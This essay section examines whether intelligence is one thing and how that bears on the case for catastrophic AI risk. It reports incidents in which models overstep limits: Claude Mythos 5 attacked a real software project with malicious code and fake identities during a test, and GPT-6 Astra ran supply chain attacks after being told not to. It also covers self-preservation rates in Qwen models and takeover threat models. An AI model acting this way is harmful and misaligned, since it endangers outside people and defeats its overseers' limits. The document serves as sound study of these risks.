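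Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect was much stronger on some questions than on others. They could predict part of this pattern from the model's internal numbers before the narrow training, and even from those of the pretrained model, before its developers had made it into an assistant. The same narrow training should therefore affect models with different histories differently. Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules, but none taught the narrow task as well while doing clearly less damage elsewhere.

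These results complicate Soares's prediction that abilities will generalise to new situations but good behaviour will not. Bad behaviour learned from a small set of examples generalised to very different situations. Good behaviour might do the same, but if behaviour generalises easily, later training may also replace it easily.

### Mythos 5 and its relatives

The clearest case of models from one developer behaving differently comes from an incident during a routine AISI test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its systems. The models in the test had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software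 project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack failed.

AISI published its investigation in October. Its researchers restarted the model partway through the task with an edited summary, which said that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked, it could agree that the attack would be harmful and then carry on. So a questionnaire about its values would have been a poor guide to its behavior.

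Other models behaved differently when started from the same point. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

Anthropic had already studied several similar incidents in its own security exercises. In one, Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. This closely resembles the chain of intermediate goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described, and it began with an ordinary exercise. But Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal beyond completing it.

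In a simulated version of this incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so nobody knows how they would have acted in a real environment.

The models in the original incidents also responded to different information. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, though in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When researchers added clues that it did not have permission, it attacked much less often.

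OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI simulations with the cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Some of that rise may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack, because only completed attacks count.

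Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. So whether Astra or Sol behaves better depends on the test.

### Training or architecture?

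Successive products differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what changed their behavior. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning that led Mythos 5 to treat real targets as simulated, but it found in a separate test that more training on good conduct reduced such reasoning.

Models with a common origin provide cleaner comparisons. Two versions of Qwen3-30B started from the same pretrained model but were then trained differently. Migliarini and colleagues found a self-preservation rate of 76.6% in the version that answers directly and 33.2% in the version that reasons first. Some of this gap may come from the reasoning itself. A smaller Qwen model had a rate of 41.6% with reasoning switched on and 85.6% with it switched off, although its parameters didn't change.

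*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. At each stage the model answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown and deceiving people, and another model judged whether the answers showed instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour (%) |
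| --- | --- |
| After imitating good answers | 25.0 |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8 |

The rate of instrumental behaviour rose during reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting point. Someone who expects convergence might have predicted a steady rise, because reinforcement learning rewards results. The exact figures are doubtful, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length may have been cut off before it reached a decision. The training rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, which gave the model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. Training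 on long tasks in the outside world might have a different effect.

These comparisons show that training can greatly change a model's behavior while its architecture stays the same. They don't show that architecture has no effect, because none of them changed the architecture while keeping the training fixed. Merrill and colleagues' transformer and hybrid had nearly the same pretraining, so they would be a good pair for that experiment if both also received identical training as assistants.

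## Does the case for catastrophic risk need intelligence to be one thing?

The abilities of AI models are only partly linked, and models with similar abilities can behave very differently when their goals are at stake. Whether this weakens the argument for catastrophic risk depends on where the argument relies on intelligence being one thing. The table gives the argument's standard form and marks where it relies on any of the four claims: that one scale can rank all minds, that one mechanism produces competence in many domains, that ability transfers, and that capable agents of every design pursue similar intermediate goals.

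| | Premise | Claims it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Developers will build machines that far surpass people in nearly every important domain. | Common mechanism and transfer make it likelier, but it could be true without them |
| 2 | A machine can be this capable whatever its final goal is. | None |
| 3 | Almost any final goal will give such a machine reasons to gain power and to stay switched on. | Shared conduct |
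| 4 | Developers will fail to give some of these machines goals that outweigh those reasons. | None, though Soares's sharp left turn supports it with common mechanism and transfer |
| 5 | Those machines will be able to take control from people and keep it. | None, if it refers to particular abilities |

If all five are true, people will permanently lose control of their future and may die out.

The right-hand column does not include the single-scale claim. Premise 1 depends more than the other premises on what intelligence is like. If abilities are separate, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, developers can still make the premise true, but it will probably take them longer.

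People often defend premise 5 with a ranking by intelligence. They argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines would control our fate. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Ranking higher in intelligence therefore doesn't bring control without the right abilities.

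### Two meanings of one word

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the same abilities we have but to a greater degree. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning the goal. The argument would then be invalid, like this one: light things are easy to carry, white suitcases are light, so white suitcases are easy to carry.

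Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises, and they try each meaning in turn. The first is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to doubt the point of it. A machine that was better than people at thinking should be able to do this too, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe that it could keep just any goal.

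Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero already has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the battle is worth losing.

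Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go-playing system called AlphaGo+++. According to the risk argument, it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, that it can't win while switched off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently can't work out that killing everyone is bad, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because they see no reason why a system that can discover what is relevant to winning couldn't also discover that it should think about whether to win.

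### Considering a thought and accepting it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of a mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal. For example, considering actions beyond the chessboard is useful to a machine whose goal is to win at chess, so he counts that ability as instrumental.

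As for the forbidden thoughts, he distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. Anyone can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but a more intelligent person is less likely to accept it. AlphaGo+++ can likewise consider the thought that killing everyone is bad even if doing so makes no difference to Go. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the thought is false, and the machine is intelligent enough to reject it. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can agree that the thought is true and still have no reason to care.

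Müller and Cannon also asked for criticism on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, where one commenter asked readers to put themselves in the machine's place. In the commenter's example, you learn for certain that you live in a simulation, that everyone around you is an unconscious computer character, and that the real human race is in prison. The prisoners will go free if white wins a certain game of Go, and will be tortured for ever if black wins. Most people would then bribe or even kill the characters to help white, and would care very little whether this was honourable. The example is persuasive because we care about the prisoners, and the machine would not share that concern. But it does show that someone can understand a consideration perfectly well and give it no weight.

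Müller and Cannon could reply that people do sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. Häggström answers that a machine needs some standard for comparing goals, and its present goal is the only standard it has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips. It usually wouldn't, so the machine would keep its old goal. It would change if, for example, a more powerful machine offered it a huge number of paperclips to do so.

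### When the reply fails

Häggström's reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination of disputed philosophical views the Moral Realism Tall Order. His reply can survive the first view, moral realism, if either of the others is false. In the LessWrong discussion, a convinced moral realist agreed that a paperclip machine might learn that its conduct was wrong and carry on.

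Häggström admits that part of his case is circular. An evolutionary biologist asked him why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. He answered that a machine that changed its mind would never have had paperclips as its final goal. His answer assumes that a machine can have such a fixed goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

He concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true, and gives it a one in four chance of being true. The overall risk is then 15%. The zero may be too low, because the true morality might not require our survival. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that it would require a machine to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure.

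Häggström has the stronger argument on the logic. Müller and Cannon treat a machine's failure to act on a thought as if it were an inability to have the thought. Without that step, a machine can have intelligence broad enough to be dangerous and still keep its final goal. Like the orthogonality thesis, this shows only that such machines are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the thesis is easy to read as making all pairings of intelligence and motivation about equally likely. Premise 4 doesn't require that, but it does require dangerous pairings to be reasonably likely given how developers actually train machines.

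His reply also describes a machine with one definite final goal. He doubts that people have one, and thinks this is why they try out different aims and are open to influence. Language models may be more like people in this respect, since they learned from human writing and nobody programmed a final goal into them. If so, Müller and Cannon are right that reflection could change a machine's goals, though it might not improve them. Another commenter on LessWrong imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who become much more intelligent but still prefer their own countries.

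Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They also accepted on LessWrong that the argument might not require machines to be definitely out of human control. Many people who worry about AI claim only that the chance of losing control is too high.

### Better at two thousand things

The meaning of "intelligence" matters less if the argument can be made without the word. Carlsmith uses it as a label for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers who dislike the word to substitute the list. His argument concerns machines that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. These machines also make and carry out plans, and they understand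 fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

His first premise is that such machines will become possible and affordable by 2070. The next three are that people will have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that some will seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The last two are that this will permanently disempower nearly everyone and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The argument does not rank minds on a single scale. Carlsmith agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, but people can still prefer a mansion to a shack even though the quality of a house has many dimensions too.

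Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page "Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?" If a man composes better music than his sister and she writes better novels, there may be no answer to the question of which is smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are equally smart.

Skills don't come in units, which is a problem for this reply. Someone who can cook 2,000 dishes has 2,000 skills on one count and one skill on another, and researchers can likewise divide up environments in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by adding that machines need only surpass people at skills of immense practical importance. Because that condition is enough by itself, the figure of 2,000 adds nothing to the reply.

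The case for catastrophic risk leaves open which skills a machine would need, and how many. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong uses a toy model that gives each machine a score for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and assumes its power is the product of the three scores. The table adds another possible rule, that a machine is only as powerful as its lowest score.

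| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power as the product | Power as the lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 5 |

Suppose that all three machines take equal effort to build. The most lopsided one is the most powerful under Armstrong's rule, while the balanced one is the most powerful under the other rule. Armstrong suggests that the most dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general ability with an overwhelming advantage in one area.

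The right rule depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A machine that was brilliant at persuasion but poor at science could persuade scientists to work for it. But to operate without people, it would have to run power stations and chip factories itself, and persuasion wouldn't help with that. So the abilities that let a machine take power may not be enough for it to survive alone. Even a machine that couldn't survive alone could do terrible damage before it failed.

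### Spreading the abilities around

The abilities also don't have to be in one machine. Carlsmith counts power-seeking by AI systems "in aggregate", so his fifth premise could be true even if no single system were capable of a takeover. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but the argument then relies more on several machines cooperating or happening to work toward the same result, whereas one bad set of goals is enough if a single machine has every necessary ability. Today's models often behave differently in the same situation.

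AI could also cause a catastrophe without seeking power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe usually discussed, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. Disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses from automation could each do limited harm while gradually weakening markets, governments and people's trust in one another. A shock that a healthy society would survive might then cause an irreversible collapse.

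This could happen even if every AI system were narrow and none of the four claims were true. But the arguments about orthogonality and convergence don't support it. Because societies have recovered from wars and depressions, believing it would happen requires separate evidence that the harms would reinforce one another faster than people could repair the damage.

### Services instead of agents

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a large and growing collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Drexler writes in the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that "The “C” in CAIS does the work of “G” in AGI". One of the services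 is developing new services, so the collection as a whole can meet almost any demand, although no single system in it has to be general.

An intelligence explosion is possible in this picture too. AI research consists of tasks, and services can automate more and more of them, so AI could improve at an accelerating rate without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks this is a shorter path than building a self-improving agent.

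Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a very high level can serve a limited one, such as translating a contract by noon. Gathering resources or guarding its own existence would only slow the translator down. These convergent goals are useful to an agent whose aims extend indefinitely into the future, and Drexler sees no need for a service to have such aims. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone leads to power-seeking. Bostrom could accept much of it, since he claims only that most final goals lead to power-seeking, but it does give engineers a way to avoid the problem.

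They may not take it, however. A single language model can now translate, write programs and plan, so building one system with many abilities has turned out to be easier than Drexler's picture might suggest. Companies also sell these models as agents that can work on long tasks with little supervision. Many of these tasks still have an end point, as Drexler would recommend, but that doesn't guarantee limits on the methods a system uses. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a task with an end point when it attacked a real software project.

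Someone could also join the specialists together. This is how Armstrong usually pictures AI risk, though in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* he doubts that it would be easy. Planning an expedition like Columbus's means deciding how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew. Experts on each task can't settle this separately, because time spent on one is taken from the others. In Armstrong's toy model, merging a machine that scores 100, 5 and 5 with one that scores 5, 100 and 5 might yield a machine that scores only 21, 21 and 5. The product of its scores would be 2,205, less than the 2,500 for either original machine. A perfect merger would score 100, 100 and 5, for a product of 50,000.

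Since Armstrong wrote in 2014, language models have made it easier to join separate systems. In the humanoid robot tests, language models worked clumsily with a separate balance controller, but nobody had to design a new mind to combine them. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that a person can also do the joining, so a narrow tool and its owner together have at least some general intelligence.

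Drexler says that services bring "ample risks", because they could help people build dangerous agents, empower criminals, and make products more addictive. The organisations that use them may pursue power even if the services don't. He hopes that a world with superintelligent security services could keep a dangerous agent under control if one arrived later. His proposal shows that one of premises 1 and 3 could be true without the other, since very capable AI need not consist of agents with open-ended goals, but it doesn't show that AI will develop that way.

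### Separate risks and separate remedies

Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists and pluralists also expect different dangers. Realists worry mainly about a superintelligent agent and look for general safety methods, which should work on a strong system if they work on a weaker one. Pluralists see many unrelated dangers, such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation. They want a separate remedy for each, because a safeguard for medical chatbots may be useless in a self-driving car.

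Realists also tend to favour rules that depend on how capable a system is, whatever people use it for, while pluralists tend to favour separate rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, although the version that became law in 2024 also has rules for general-purpose models.

These are tendencies, not logical consequences. Carlsmith thinks intelligence has many dimensions and still fears a takeover. Someone who believes in a single universal intelligence can also object to biased software in courts. A pluralist can dismiss a takeover only by showing that no system, or combination of systems, will have the abilities a takeover requires, and the variety of possible minds doesn't show this.

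Strict pluralism also creates a practical difficulty, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If people can't compare a machine's abilities with their own by any common measure, it is hard to see how they could tell that the machine was becoming dangerous. Regulators could still measure particular abilities, for example by counting how often a model breaks into a test network, but they would have to know in advance which ones to measure.

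### Is an uneven machine safer?

Uneven abilities could make a machine easier to stop. Armstrong points out in the discussion of his post that a general intelligence can search through many ways of taking power, while a narrow one has only one thing to try. Another commenter imagines a machine that is superb at making paperclips but mediocre at mining and research. People might corner and destroy it before it invented anything that could save it. The commenter adds that several such machines with different strengths would be harder to fight because they would try more approaches at once.

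A defence of this kind works only while the weakness lasts. AI went from almost total failure at the ARC-AGI-3 games to a near-perfect score within six months, so a defence that relied on AI being bad at unfamiliar games would soon have failed. People or other software can also make up for a weakness, as the robot's balance controller did.

Weaknesses can mislead testers too. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent weakness at the same games came from test software that discarded its reasoning. If AI is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, testers who see a model make a childish mistake may also underestimate its ability at other tasks.

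Some weaknesses make an AI system more dangerous. Mythos 5 was good enough at hacking to attack real software, but its reasoning about whether its targets were real was biased. A system worse at hacking would have done less harm, and one better at telling a test from the real world might have too. In Armstrong's model, a low score can only make a machine less powerful, which leaves out cases like this, where the missing ability might have restrained the machine.

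A machine with uneven abilities is safer if it lacks something that the harm requires and nobody can supply, but more dangerous if it lacks judgement about when to use its strengths. An overall score doesn't show which of these it lacks. Developers who want to rely on a weakness for safety have to test every new model for it, with the tools and human help the model would have in use.
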